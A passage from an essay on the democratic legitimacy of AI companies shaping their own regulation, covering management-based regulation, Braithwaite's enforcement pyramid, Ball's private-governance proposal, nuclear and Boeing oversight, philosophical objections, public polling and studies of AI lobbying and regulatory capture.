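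Defenders of a larger role can reply that a legislature may delegate authority to experts, as it does with central banks. Estlund does not object in principle. In *On Bosses* (Cato Unbound, 2006), he says the question "What makes you boss?" can sometimes have a satisfactory answer. An act of a legislature can be such an answer, but then a company's authority comes from the legislature. The company's expertise is only a reason to choose it, and the legislature could instead choose a university or a new agency, or pay to train its own experts.

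Estlund objects to rule by experts partly because it places some people formally and permanently under the rule of others, whereas under majority rule anyone may be in the majority next time. Landa and Pevnick (2019) argue that this defense of direct democracy doesn't automatically extend to representative government, in which a few people also make the decisions. The natural response is that voters can remove their representatives. A similar defense of delegating decisions to a company would fail if the company had become too entrenched to replace.

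In *Carter v. Carter Coal Co.* (1936), the US Supreme Court struck down a law that let a majority of coal producers and miners fix hours and wages for the rest. The Court objected especially to giving private parties power over competitors whose interests might conflict with theirs. Four years later, in *Sunshine Anthracite Coal Co. v. Adkins*, the Court upheld a revised law under which producers proposed minimum prices and a federal commission could approve, reject or change them. The producers knew as much about coal in both cases, but only the later law gave a public body the final decision.

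### How to use companies' knowledge under supervision

Several theories of regulation explain how a government might use a company's knowledge without giving up control. Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, distinguish rules by the stage at which they intervene. A government can prescribe a technology or procedure, such as a particular filter on a chimney, or set a result, such as a maximum level of pollution. In management-based regulation, which includes safety frameworks, the government instead requires a company to analyze its own risks, write a plan to control them and follow the plan.

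Their clearest example is food safety. US inspectors traditionally looked at and smelled carcasses in meat plants, but bacteria are hard to detect that way. In 1996 the Department of Agriculture began to require each meat and poultry company to identify the hazards at every stage of processing and the points at which it could control them. For each point, the company must set a limit, monitor it, keep records, and decide in advance what to do if the process exceeds the limit. No official has to approve the plan beforehand, but inspectors may read the plan and records and take their own samples. They can also find a company in violation because its plan is inadequate, a power that California's attorney general lacks over AI companies with weak safety frameworks.

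Coglianese and Lazer argue that letting companies write their own rules puts decisions in the hands of those who know most about the risks, and that companies may be more willing to follow those rules. They think this works best when the regulated companies differ widely and when regulators can't easily measure the result. Frontier AI clearly meets the second condition, since nobody can directly observe how much a safety plan has reduced the chance of a catastrophe. It is less clear that the companies differ enough. Ball and Ramakrishnan count only five to ten frontier developers in the United States, so a well-staffed agency could probably study each one and write suitable requirements itself.

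Management-based regulation also has a democratic drawback. It moves discretion over policy from the regulator to the company, as Coglianese and Lazer note in a 2001 working paper. A developer that decides which test result should delay a release is also deciding how much danger other people will face. Experience in environmental policy gives another reason for caution. In *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance*, Coglianese and Nash conclude that such strategies can help the environment, but that the gains are too small or unreliable for society to depend on them.

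What happens when a company abuses its discretion? The criminologist John Braithwaite devised an answer called the enforcement pyramid, which he later developed with the legal scholar Ian Ayres. Braithwaite, in *Convergence in Models of Regulatory Strategy*, starts from the observation that most companies obey most laws simply because they are laws, while some obey only when it pays. Punishing everyone would alienate the companies that mean well, and trusting everyone would let the others cheat. A regulator should therefore begin with persuasion and become tougher only when a company fails to cooperate. In his example, the steps are:

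1. persuasion
2. a warning letter
3. a civil fine
4. criminal prosecution
5. a temporary shutdown or suspension of the company's license
6. permanent loss of the license

If the company reforms, the regulator forgives it and returns to persuasion. Braithwaite expects most cases never to go beyond persuasion, because companies know what would follow. He describes a second pyramid for whole industries, in which the government first lets an industry regulate itself. If the industry abuses this freedom, the government makes self-regulation compulsory and enforceable, then imposes its own detailed rules, at first with discretion over punishment and finally without it. Ayres and Braithwaite also wanted public-interest groups to take part as a third party.

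Intermediate sanctions matter as much as the harshest one. Braithwaite argues that an agency that can only take a television station off the air will almost never do so, and that the station knows this. Federal policy on AI in 2026 had few intermediate sanctions. The White House accord relied on persuasion alone, while the export controls of June led Anthropic to withdraw its best models within hours. A developer could therefore reasonably expect no response to a minor breach.

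Braithwaite's theory draws partly on a study of 96 Australian regulators, which identified a group of agencies that had enormous powers and hardly ever used them. He admits that he could not tell from the data whether these agencies achieved more than others. *Responsive Regulation*, a web page about his work, lists later studies that he regards as evidence that the approach is effective. The approach assumes that the regulator can tell when a company is cheating, which is difficult if the company holds most of the relevant knowledge.

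Dean Ball, a policy researcher who later joined the White House science office, proposed to address this problem by moving the expertise into new organizations. His paper *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes that a government commission license private bodies that have technical skill and are independent of the industry. These bodies would write safety standards, and developers could choose one to certify them and audit them every year. In return, a certified developer would be protected from tort claims (lawsuits for damages) over harm that users cause by misusing its models. It would lose this protection if it broke the standards or acted recklessly, deceitfully or with gross negligence.

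Ball wants several private bodies to compete, because he expects a single government regulator to be slow and to keep adding requirements. But competition could lead developers to pick the most lenient body. To deter this, the commission could revoke a negligent body's license, which would end legal protection for every developer under that body. Ball calls this a blunt instrument. A commission might hesitate to strip several of the country's largest AI companies of protection because one of them had misbehaved. Braithwaite found the same weakness in the power to close a television station.

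Under Ball's plan the companies wouldn't write the standards, which makes it much easier to defend on democratic grounds than a safety framework that no official can reject. He says the private bodies would get all their authority from the commission, so he avoids Estlund's fallacy. Ball recognizes that these bodies would need staff from the AI industry, and he suggests limiting their number and making them sell their shares in AI companies. The industry contributed to the idea itself, since one of his main sources is a paper by Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic.

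The harder objection is that some people would lose a right to sue. If a stranger used a certified model to make a pathogen, someone who fell ill from it could not recover damages in tort from the model's developer unless the developer had behaved very badly. Ball argues that nobody sues the phone company over telephone fraud, and that a company selling something as general as intelligence cannot pay for every misuse of it. But a developer can train a model to refuse to help with a biological weapon, while a phone company can't do much about what callers say. Ball would accept a weaker version that reduces or removes the protection when deaths or property damage exceed a set amount. That version would suit catastrophic risks better, since careless certification would do the most harm there.

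### Nuclear plants and the Boeing 737 MAX

How well companies check themselves depends heavily on the conditions, as two American industries show. In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. By the end of the year, the companies that ran the country's nuclear plants had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to set standards and inspect one another's plants. The title of Joseph Rees's history of INPO, *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), refers to the companies' belief that another serious accident at any plant could end public tolerance for all of them.

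INPO graded each plant using teams that included experienced staff from other companies. Its president discussed the grades in front of the assembled chief executives, who did not want their peers to see them at the bottom. Rees judges the system a considerable success, but he also shows that it depended on the government's power to shut plants down. INPO had criticized the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, shut the plant down after learning that operators had slept on duty. INPO then pressed the company's board for change, and the company's top executives left.

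The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has long delegated some of its design checks to employees of aircraft manufacturers, because it lacks the staff and some of the expertise to do them all itself. Boeing selected, paid and managed the employees who did this work for the 737 MAX. The new aircraft had software called MCAS that could push its nose down automatically in response to a reading from a single sensor. Boeing made MCAS much more powerful during development, but key FAA officials did not learn of the change, and the pilots' manual did not mention the software. Faulty readings triggered MCAS on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, and both planes crashed, killing 346 people in total.

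The FAA had delegated some of its work to Boeing because Boeing knew the aircraft best, but this difference in knowledge also made it harder for the agency to notice when Boeing left something out. A US House committee concluded in 2020 that Boeing had withheld crucial information from the FAA and that the agency had failed in its oversight. Congress tightened the rules on delegation that December.

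Both industries had plenty of expertise, so expertise doesn't explain why the two arrangements turned out so differently. An INPO inspector usually worked for INPO or another utility, while a Boeing employee who found a problem when checking on the FAA's behalf was delaying their own employer's product. The utilities mostly sold electricity in separate territories and gained little from a neighbor's trouble. Boeing was racing to match a new Airbus and had promised airlines that pilots would not need costly simulator training. The NRC kept its own inspectors at the plants and did inspections in addition to INPO's, whereas Boeing's checks partly replaced the FAA's. INPO mostly judged how well people ran familiar reactors, while the FAA needed to understand a feature that was changing during development.

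Two cases aren't enough to show which of these differences mattered most, and nuclear plants had other reasons to improve after 1979, including stricter federal rules. INPO is also an imperfect democratic model because it kept its grades from the public.

Frontier developers are more like Boeing in most of these respects. They compete to release new models, their systems change quickly, and their own employees run most of their safety tests. They may share some of the nuclear companies' fear, since a catastrophe caused by one developer could turn the public against all of them. But a smaller failure might only send customers to a rival. The White House accord brings the companies together to agree on standards, as INPO did, but it has no peer inspections. It also has no equivalent of the NRC to back it with its own inspectors and a clear legal power to shut a system down.

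## Why do critics deny companies the standing of citizens?

Even a developer with perfect knowledge and a strict regulator would face the more basic objection that a company is the wrong kind of body to take part in making law. Citizens hold that right as equals and don't have to prove any expertise before voting. Some companies now act as though they had similar standing. *Citizen Corp* (2022), a law review article on companies that take sides in divisive public disputes, argues that these companies do what citizens do, but calls them "supercitizens" because of their size and complexity.

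Critics object that companies can spoil the result of a vote, that they represent nobody, that people can't contest companies' decisions, and that nobody has authorized them to govern. These objections don't all rule out the same roles.

### Investment as a second vote

In *The Uneasy Relationship Between Democracy and Capital*, the political philosopher Thomas Christiano (2010) asks whether people can violate democratic norms simply by using their private property. A legislature might raise the minimum wage because it wants the poorest workers to earn more and keep their jobs, and an employer might respond by firing some of them. Or the legislature might limit carbon emissions, and a manufacturer might move to a country with looser limits. Both companies have obeyed the law, but they have stopped citizens from getting what they chose, which an ordinary voter on the losing side has no power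 to do.

Christiano concludes that companies owe it to a democratic government not only to comply faithfully with the law but also to cooperate with the government's aims, even when this costs them some profit. He accepts that this duty has limits. In his view, owners of capital are wrong to be willing to use their power against a democratic decision, though it isn't wrong in itself that they have more power than other people.

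A company can often get the same result with a threat. In 2018 Seattle's city council passed a tax on large employers to pay for aid to homeless people. Amazon threatened to stop an expansion that would have added about 7,000 jobs, and the council repealed the tax. In May 2023 Altman said that OpenAI might stop operating in Europe if it couldn't comply with the AI Act, then said within days that it had no plans to leave.

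Altman may have been giving information or making a threat. The philosopher G. A. Cohen described a kidnapper who argues that the parents should pay because otherwise they won't get their child back. The claim is true, but only because the kidnapper makes it true. Philosophers who build on Christiano's work suggest asking whether a company would give the same warning if it didn't care whether the bill passed. A developer that can't meet a requirement would still say so, while one that merely dislikes it would have no reason to talk about leaving. Legislators may struggle to tell the two apart because the developer has most of the technical facts.

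This test also avoids a weakness in Christiano's own account. Legislatures nearly always want to keep jobs, so almost any relocation could count as defying them, even one the workers voted for because housing was cheaper elsewhere.

Not everyone objects to companies using their economic power in politics. *The Political Economy of Corporate Exit* (2018) says a company might withdraw from a place over its laws either to make a public choice economically costly or to avoid complicity in a law that violates its values. It adds that citizens can use this power when ordinary political channels are closed to them. In 2016 PayPal canceled a planned facility in North Carolina over a state law that stopped cities from banning discrimination based on gender identity, and the legislature later repealed the law. Many people welcomed the repeal, but North Carolina's residents had no more control over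 PayPal than Seattle's had over Amazon. Anyone who approves of only one of these cases is probably judging the policy rather than the method.

Defenders of companies can also reply that a company is an association of people, who don't lose their rights by acting together. The US Supreme Court reasoned similarly in *Citizens United v. FEC* (2010), when it struck down limits on independent political spending by corporations. Epstein's paper *Citizens United v. FEC* (2013) argues that big corporations should have this right, though he thinks they don't want it. The reply works well for speech. If ten engineers may each write to a senator, it would be odd to forbid a joint letter. But the engineers and shareholders can already vote and speak for themselves, and the association argument doesn't justify giving them more political power through the company.

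Christiano's argument therefore leaves companies free to petition and give evidence, as long as they don't back their requests with threats. It counts against co-drafting when a company has access that others lack. It also restricts rule-making, because a developer that writes its own safety framework would have to pursue the legislature's aim even at some expense to its own interests, and couldn't promise as little as the law allows.

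### Whom does a company represent?

Palazzo and Scherer (2006), in *Corporate Legitimacy as Deliberation*, defend a larger political role for companies. Global firms often operate beyond the effective reach of any one government, and some already do work that governments used to do, such as setting labor standards or providing health care. Milton Friedman thought a company should make a profit within the law and ethical custom. Palazzo and Scherer reply that a global firm faces many conflicting laws and customs, so it can't earn legitimacy just by conforming to them. They think it should instead argue in public with the people its decisions affect, giving good reasons and accepting better arguments when others make them. They don't think lobbying or public relations can earn this kind of legitimacy, and warn that these may make the public angrier.

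They developed the idea further in *The New Political Role of Business in a Globalized World* (2011), which describes firms as filling a regulatory vacuum. They also admit that deliberation has limits. Bad conditions in clothing factories became a public issue because activists pressured the companies, and some conflicts over values leave no room for agreement.

Hussain and Moriarty (2018) argue in *Accountable to Whom?* that this model gives companies the wrong job. They distinguish *functionaries*, who must answer to public deliberation, from *supervising authorities*, who take part in it and hold others to account. A developer acts as a functionary when it explains its safety tests to a committee, and as a supervising authority when it votes on the standard for everybody's tests. Companies vote on standards alongside environmental and social groups in the Forest Stewardship Council, which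 certifies timber from well-managed forests.

Hussain and Moriarty mainly object that companies, because they compete in markets, are under constant pressure to argue for whatever raises profits instead of what serves the common good. Reducing their power wouldn't solve this, because a small company with one vote among fifty would face the same pressure. A company also can't claim to speak for its members' political views, because people mostly join companies to earn money, just as they join a basketball team to play basketball.

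In slides for a talk on the same subject, Hussain and Moriarty conclude that companies should participate "as expert consultants, not as principals". On this view, a developer could give evidence and answer drafters' technical questions, but it could not have its own say in drafting the rules, make them itself or judge whether it complies. The two philosophers were writing about bodies outside the state, but companies are no less driven by profit when they lobby Congress. Their view fits awkwardly with petitioning, because a petitioner argues for the policy it prefers, which a good consultant doesn't do. A company may still petition, but legislators would not have to give its preferences any weight beyond that of the evidence behind them.

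Companies might reply that they are affected parties. Many democratic theorists hold that everyone affected by a decision should have some part in making it, and a law on frontier models plainly affects developers. However, Archon Fung explains this principle through government's effects on individuals' security, prosperity and well-being. A company's losses matter in this sense because its employees, investors and customers bear them. That is a good reason to let a company describe the costs of a bill, but it gives the company no priority over people who might die in an attack that its model made possible. Those people rarely have a representative present when the bill is discussed.

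Another reply is that legislators routinely consult unions and charities, which nobody elects either. Hussain and Moriarty think the difference is that people join an advocacy group because they share its political view, and leave if that view changes. This is true of groups with many paying members, but much less true of those that depend on a few rich donors, as some groups that campaign on AI do. Unions usually elect their leaders, but many workers join for better pay and disagree with the union's politics. Hussain and Moriarty accept part of this point, because they would admit only organizations that meet a standard of political representativeness, and they concede that some legitimate interests have no organization to represent them. Legislators who applied that standard fairly would also have to reject some of the industry's critics as co-drafters.

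Even a developer with a strong mission may not meet the standard, because its employees don't elect its leaders. Hussain and Moriarty acknowledge that some employees choose a company for its values, and many people have joined Anthropic because they worry about AI. Employees can object by resigning, as one Anthropic researcher who feared that AI might wipe out humanity did publicly in September 2026. But resigning gives them no control over what the company tells Congress.

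### Power that nobody can contest

In *Republicanism* (1997), the philosopher Philip Pettit argues that people can be unfree even when nobody interferes with them. A kind master may not mistreat his slave, but he could change his mind at any time and the slave could not stop him. Pettit calls this *domination*, the power to interfere in another person's life without being answerable to that person.

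A case from spring 2026 shows why this worries critics of AI companies. Anthropic had built Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find unknown security flaws in every major operating system and web browser. According to Just Security's *The Governance Gap Mythos Exposed*, the company decided on its own not to release the model widely. It instead gave access to a handful of critical-infrastructure providers and committed $100 million to help them strengthen their systems. No regulator could have required this restraint or stopped the company from releasing the model widely. The article describes the public as relieved but not protected. Pettit would say much the same of the slave, although the comparison is loose, because most of the harm from a release would have come from other people misusing the model.

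On this view, a company's good behavior does not make its power acceptable, because people need a practical way to contest its decisions. The argument therefore rules out letting a developer be the only judge of its own compliance, or letting it write rules that no official can reject, as in California. It is a much weaker objection to co-drafting, provided that legislators can and do rewrite the draft. It would also allow a developer to write a framework under an authority with the European Commission's powers.

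In *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, the philosopher Seth Lazar thinks Pettit asks for too much. Nobody could remove every possibility of interference, and Lazar doesn't think it would be desirable to try. He prefers to ask how likely wrongful interference is, and to treat equality and collective self-government as separate concerns. A regulator that made abuse unlikely would meet his standard for interference even if it couldn't make abuse impossible.

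A serious reply in the companies' favor is that governments can dominate people too. No outsider could examine the Commerce Department's reasons for its export controls on Anthropic, and Anthropic's refusal to help the Pentagon with mass surveillance arguably protected citizens from their own government. A society may have less domination when several bodies can say no than when only the president can. This is a good argument for letting companies refuse work and challenge orders, and it becomes stronger if a government starts to dismantle democratic checks. But it doesn't support letting a company write binding rules, because the public would then face two unchecked powers.

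Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, tried to measure domination and legitimacy in practice. The paper rates six arrangements:

- software that estimates the risk of reoffending for US state courts
- the regulation of AI medical devices by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA)
- the EU's AI Act
- international nuclear inspection, as an analogy
- the UK's AI Safety Institute
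- the voluntary commitments of frontier developers

Each is rated strong, adequate, strained or failing on six standards: legitimacy, non-domination, accountability, the ability to correct or stop a system, local control and resilience. Legitimacy requires public reasons that the people under an arrangement could reasonably accept, and non-domination requires that the people it affects can effectively challenge decisions.

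Legitimacy and non-domination came under strain more consistently than resilience or the ability to correct a system. The court software strains both, for example, because a company's trade secrets prevent defendants from inspecting the program that influences their sentences. Rost expects such problems to grow as AI becomes more capable. People can't accept or contest reasons they can't follow, whereas an overseer can sometimes switch off a system without understanding it.

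One person made the ratings and also designed the framework, originally for the extreme case of superintelligent AI. Six cases are also too few to establish a cause. The most capable models are covered by voluntary commitments, the weakest institution in the sample, so the pattern might reflect weak institutions more than powerful AI. Rost presents the findings as hypotheses for other raters to test. The FDA's "strong" rating for accountability gives some support to the more hopeful reading that good institutions can supervise technical products well, although most of the devices it reviews are far simpler than a frontier model.

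### Who authorized them?

Lazar separates the questions of what power is used for, how it is used and who uses it. A company might have excellent aims and fair procedures and still be the wrong body to govern. Like Estlund, Lazar denies that competence gives anyone the right to rule. He thinks that right comes from democratic authorization, which leaves those who govern under the control of the governed.

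Authorization must also be public. Lazar imagines a town that decides to appoint a hundred litter constables. A computer picks them in secret and nobody keeps a record. A stranger then orders you to pick up litter that you didn't drop. The stranger may be a constable but can't prove it, so Lazar concludes that the town has failed to give the constables authority. The secret US framework for testing frontier models has a similar defect, because the public can't tell whether a developer is following it.

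Those who govern therefore owe the public an explanation. Lazar says they owe it to the whole political community as well as to the people a decision directly affects, and that a reasonably competent citizen should be able to judge from it whether someone is using power properly. A developer would have to explain which rule it applied, what evidence it used, who made the decision and where that person's authority came from. It wouldn't have to give a technical account of how a neural network works.

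Some of this evidence, such as test results on biological weapons, could be dangerous to publish. Lazar considers a similar problem with military AI and argues that the armed forces should explain themselves to elected representatives in a secure setting. Likewise, a company that can't safely publish its evidence should still disclose it to a smaller audience. The same would apply to many trade secrets in a safety framework.

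Lazar's account doesn't restrict companies that only petition lawmakers or supply evidence, since they don't govern anyone. Under his account, the public must be able to find out who drafted a law, and a company may make rules or judge its own compliance only if a legislature has given it a limited mandate, like a central bank's. He illustrates the need for these limits with copyright. Online platforms that enforce it for governments remove too much material because they want to avoid liability, and so in effect rewrite the law. A developer deciding whether a test result counts as a catastrophic risk has the opposite incentive, to count too few.

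A company can answer that somebody has to govern in the meantime. Lazar grants that if companies don't deal responsibly with some new problems, nobody else will in the near future. He accepts that a sufficiently good end can justify unauthorized power, but only if no less objectionable means would achieve it. Even then, he thinks the people under that power still have a complaint. An emergency might therefore excuse a developer for acting alone without giving it a continuing right to do so.

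### Governments fall short too

All four arguments hold companies to a standard that real governments often fail to meet, and the public has noticed. In a September 2026 study, only 10% of US adults said that policymakers always or often base their decisions on facts (AP-NORC, 2026). A defender of the companies could fairly insist on comparing actual companies with actual governments, and might add that a careful developer does better than a careless legislature.

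A company sometimes produces better results than the government does. Anthropic, for example, showed more restraint with Mythos than US law required. Lazar says that legitimacy comes in degrees, so a flawed government may still be legitimate, and a company may still have some value as a substitute. But voters can replace a bad government, and in November 2026 they replaced the majority in Congress. They have no comparable way to replace the leaders of OpenAI or Google.

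When a government fails, state legislatures, courts and independent agencies are all candidates to take over, and the public has some control over each of them. The company that the law is meant to restrain has the weakest claim, since it profits from some of the failures. Government failures are a better argument for limits on public authority, such as published criteria and access to a judge, than for letting the company take over.

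### Charters, trusts and nonprofit parents

Some developers have changed their legal structure so that investors don't make the final decisions. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that commits itself to a public purpose. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees hold no shares, can appoint a majority of the directors. In October 2025, OpenAI's business became a public benefit corporation controlled by a nonprofit foundation, which appoints its board.

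These structures best address the worry about motive. Delaware law requires the directors of a public benefit corporation to balance shareholders' financial interests against the stated purpose and the interests of people the company materially affects. If directors give up some profit to cooperate with a law, as Christiano asks, their decision is therefore easier to defend legally than it would be in an ordinary company. But Hussain and Moriarty attribute the pressure to market competition, and a company with such a charter still has to compete. Anthropic and OpenAI still need customers and enormous amounts of capital. OpenAI's foundation also received about 26% of the business, so it has more to spend on good causes when the company is worth more.

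The public has little power to enforce any of this. In Delaware, only shareholders can sue over the balancing duty, and they generally need to hold at least 2% of the shares. Anthropic's trustees choose their own successors, and a large enough majority of shareholders can change the trust without the trustees' consent. Musk's xAI began as a public benefit corporation in 2023 and had given up that status by May 2024. OpenAI's foundation is somewhat more subject to democratic control, because the elected attorneys general of Delaware and California can take a charity to court if it neglects its purpose.

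A charter can thus make a company a more believable witness, and perhaps a better partner in drafting. But it can't supply public authorization, because the founders and investors chose the mission. It also doesn't give people whom a release might endanger a way to contest the decision. A trust would come closer to providing both if the public or its representatives could choose and remove the trustees.

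### Do people trust AI companies?

Reuters and Ipsos polled 1,277 US adults online about AI in a survey that ended on September 20, 2026. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports that 73% worried that AI companies had not gone far enough to prevent serious harm to society. Many doubted the companies' ability to regulate themselves, and most wanted federal officials to play a major role in setting safety standards. Some 55% thought slowing AI development would be good, and 13% thought it would be bad. In an August 2025 poll, 68% already wanted the government to regulate AI for public safety, according to Ipsos' *Most Americans support government regulation of AI* (2025).

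Veleonis' *America's AI Leaders Built the Case for Scale Before Earning Public Trust* (2026) reports a May survey of 1,566 registered voters. Asked which of eight large companies they trusted most to develop AI responsibly, 59% chose none or were unsure. Google came first with only 10%. Negative views exceeded positive ones by 33 percentage points for Amodei, 51 for Altman and 66 for Zuckerberg. Veleonis sells advice on public opinion to companies, so it has an interest in showing that they have a problem, but its results agree with the general trend. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* found that Americans had become less likely to trust businesses to use AI responsibly.

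Like any measure of perceived legitimacy, these figures can't settle whether companies have a right to a role. If they could, Congress's right to regulate AI would also be in doubt. In the Veleonis survey, 58% wanted more federal regulation of AI, yet 83% distrusted Congress to regulate it responsibly. Trust can also change while an institution's legal authority stays the same. The presidency changed parties between 2024 and 2026, and AP-NORC found that over that period the share of Democrats with at least moderate trust in information from federal agencies fell from 72% to 41%, while the share of Republicans rose from 26% to 49%.

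Surveys are also a poor guide to which developer deserves more trust. Voters in the Veleonis survey viewed Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft favorably and Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and xAI unfavorably. This split seems to match familiarity with older products more closely than anything the companies have done about AI safety, and 60% of the voters rarely or never used AI tools.

The polls undermine any claim that the public has silently accepted the companies' role. A developer can't point to its millions of users as a kind of electorate when most adults think the industry is doing too little to prevent harm. Ignorance of the companies' case doesn't fully explain the result, since 69% of those in the Reuters/Ipsos poll said they had followed the news that major AI companies were calling for a slowdown and more oversight. But people who followed the news may not have weighed the companies'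 argument, and none of these published results shows which of the five roles people would allow a company. Someone who thinks OpenAI has done too little about safety might still want it to testify before Congress.

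## When does lobbying become capture?

Someone who wants OpenAI to testify before Congress might still object to AI companies' lobbying. The companies hire lobbyists, who meet legislators and their staff, send them research and suggest wording for bills. Critics often call this regulatory capture, though most lobbying is legal, legislators ask for some of it, and it can improve a law. Whether lobbying weakens a company's claim to help shape regulation depends on how the company lobbies and what laws result.

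### What do lobbyists do for legislators?

*Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* (Hall and Deardorff, 2006) compares three accounts of lobbying. On the *exchange* account, lobbyists trade favors with legislators, typically campaign contributions for votes. On the *persuasion* account, lobbyists supply information that changes legislators' minds. Hall and Deardorff think lobbying is mostly a *subsidy*, in which lobbyists help legislators who already agree with them by doing work that the legislators' offices have no time for.

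The evidence that interest groups trade contributions for legislators' votes is mixed. Neither side could enforce such a deal in court, and the sums are surprisingly small. One study estimated that farm groups won votes on the 1985 farm bill by increasing their contributions by only $180, an amount that Hall and Deardorff point out even people of modest means could occasionally afford. Groups also give most to legislators who already agree with them, and think tanks with no money to donate still get plenty of access. All this evidence predates super PACs.

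The idea that lobbying works by persuasion explains why legislators meet with think tanks, but not why lobbyists spend most of their time with allies instead of undecided legislators. Legislators deciding how to vote can also get information from colleagues, party leaders and their own constituents.

The subsidy account can explain these facts. A legislator has to work to influence policy, has a small staff, and cares about several issues. Suppose a legislator wants federal preemption of state AI laws and better protection for whistleblowers, and gives each 20 hours of staff time. A company's lobbyists then offer an hour of their own work for every hour the staff spend on preemption. Preemption now gets 40 hours, and whistleblower protection still gets 20. The legislator may even move more staff time to preemption, because each hour spent there now produces two hours of work, without having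 changed their mind about either issue.

A legislator who sells votes answers to donors instead of voters, so exchange damages a law's input legitimacy even if the law turns out well. Persuasion can be legitimate if the information is accurate and critics can answer it. Tran and colleagues cite a survey of 115 former Environmental Protection Agency officials, who valued public comments that contained data and technical recommendations. However, lobbyists who supply such information have a reason to mislead.

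The legal scholar Lawrence Lessig argues that subsidy can do harm even when legislators are pursuing their own goals. In Matt Yglesias's summary, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *A model of political corruption* (2011), legislators arrive in Washington with several causes and come to depend on lobbyists for help. They end up spending more time on the parts of their agenda that moneyed interests share. Issues without rich supporters fall behind, even though nobody takes a bribe.

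Lessig's objection concerns throughput legitimacy. It applies well to companies that help draft bills, because legislators can most easily pass proposals that a company has already worked out in detail, as OpenAI did with preemption. The objection would be weaker if whistleblowers and safety researchers could give legislators as much help as companies do.

### Who pays for lobbying on AI?

OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying from July to September 2026, according to *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*, published by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight. This was 22% more than in the previous quarter and nearly 60% more than a year earlier. The three companies have spent about $37 million since the start of 2024, roughly half of it in 2026. The figures come from the companies' lobbying disclosures, which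 don't include campaign donations.

The head of one advocacy group told POGO that all the money was on the side of no regulation. But POGO's article notes that some of the companies favor more oversight, and a spending total can't show whether a company is lobbying for or against regulation.

A much larger number comes from Public Citizen, a consumer group that campaigns for AI regulation. Its report *Generative Influence* (Tanglis and O'Grady, 2026) found that 3,570 people, or 26% of all federal lobbyists, reported lobbying on AI issues at least once in 2025, up from 1,332, or 11%, in 2022. The count includes anyone whose disclosures mentioned artificial intelligence, autonomous vehicles or data centers, though 90% of the lobbyists counted in 2025 mentioned AI itself. A lobbyist who raised AI once among many subjects counts as much as one who worked on nothing else. The clients also include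 Walmart, Netflix and the American Hospital Association, so this isn't a count of people working for AI companies. It also misses lobbyists who described their work in vaguer terms, such as "energy infrastructure".

If lobbying is mostly a subsidy, the most telling figures show who employs the lobbyists. Tanglis and O'Grady also counted each pairing of a lobbyist with a client, so a lobbyist with five clients counts five times. Corporations and their trade groups accounted for 5,016 of the 6,110 pairings in 2025. Unions, universities, advocacy groups and other noncorporate clients accounted for the remaining 1,094. If both kinds of pairing involved the same amount of work on average, legislators could get more than four times as much help from business as from everyone else.

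Tanglis and O'Grady write that the surge in lobbying has "effectively throttled" federal regulation of AI. Their data don't establish this, since Congress also passed no major AI regulation between 2020 and 2022, when AI lobbying was flat. Lobbying may also have grown because there was more to lobby about. POGO cites a count of at least 99 AI bills in the current Congress.

### What counts as capture?

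*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) credits the economist George Stigler with formalizing the theory of regulatory capture. Stigler argued that industries generally acquire the regulation they live under and that it operates mainly for their benefit. Ernesto Dal Bó, also an economist, defines capture much more broadly, as any process by which special interests affect what the state does. Under that definition, a company would capture Congress by persuading it to correct a technical mistake.

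*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, by Wei, Ezell and colleagues, gives a more helpful definition. A policy counts as capture only if it goes against the public interest and industry influence brought it about. This excludes weak laws that legislators passed out of ignorance and good laws that companies lobbied for. A law that matches a company's wishes isn't necessarily the result of that company's influence. For example, Anthropic endorsed California's SB 53, but legislators might have passed the same law without its support.

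This definition is hard to apply because people disagree about what is in the public interest. When Wei and colleagues asked AI policy experts what goals regulation should have, the experts named fourteen, including preventing harm, encouraging innovation and protecting privacy. Someone who puts innovation first might welcome an exemption that a safety advocate regards as proof of capture.

Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews with experts in January and February 2024, before any American state had a safety law for frontier models. Most of the experts worked at universities, think tanks or advocacy groups, and two were current or former congressional staff. The researchers showed them a list of ways companies influence policy and asked which mattered most for AI. Experts named agenda-setting, or influencing which problems and solutions policymakers consider, in 15 interviews. They named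 direct advocacy, such as private meetings, in 13, companies' influence on academic research in 10, and the withholding or selective release of information in 9. They named donations and gifts in only 4, though the large AI super PACs did not exist yet.

A former congressional staffer said companies like to argue about technical details because they have the advantage there. The staffer compared these arguments to debating strategy with the military, which knows far more of the relevant statistics and can always produce new ones. Another expert added that focusing on technical details can turn a political question, in which many groups have a stake, into one for technicians.

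Most interviewees did not think companies had captured American AI policy, although many worried about the companies' influence. They mainly feared that the rules would be too weak or that there would be none. Only three talked about companies using regulation against their competitors.

These numbers reflect what a small group of well-informed outsiders had noticed, not how often each method worked. The researchers found the experts partly through referrals and did not invite anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose models. The list they showed the experts may also have prompted some answers.

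### Why news stories can't show how often capture succeeds

In *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture* (2026), Birhane, Angius and colleagues looked for similar tactics in the news. They listed 27 "mechanisms" of capture in five categories, based on earlier research and their discussions of news reports, then applied the list to 100 articles. They drew 25 of these at random from a collection that experts had shared in a private forum. The other 75 were Reuters stories published around three international AI summits and the final negotiations on the EU's AI Act.

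The researchers found 249 instances, and all but eleven articles had at least one. The most common kinds were attempts to influence public debate and what they call "elusion of law", such as ignoring copyright law or interpreting privacy law in a doubtful way. The most frequent justification, found in 16% of the articles, was that regulation stifles innovation.

An instance does not mean that capture succeeded. The listed mechanisms include exaggerating what a technology can do and complaining about unfair rules, and a company can do either without changing any law. The counts also depend heavily on how the researchers chose the articles. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the articles from the experts' collection but in only 3% of the Reuters stories.

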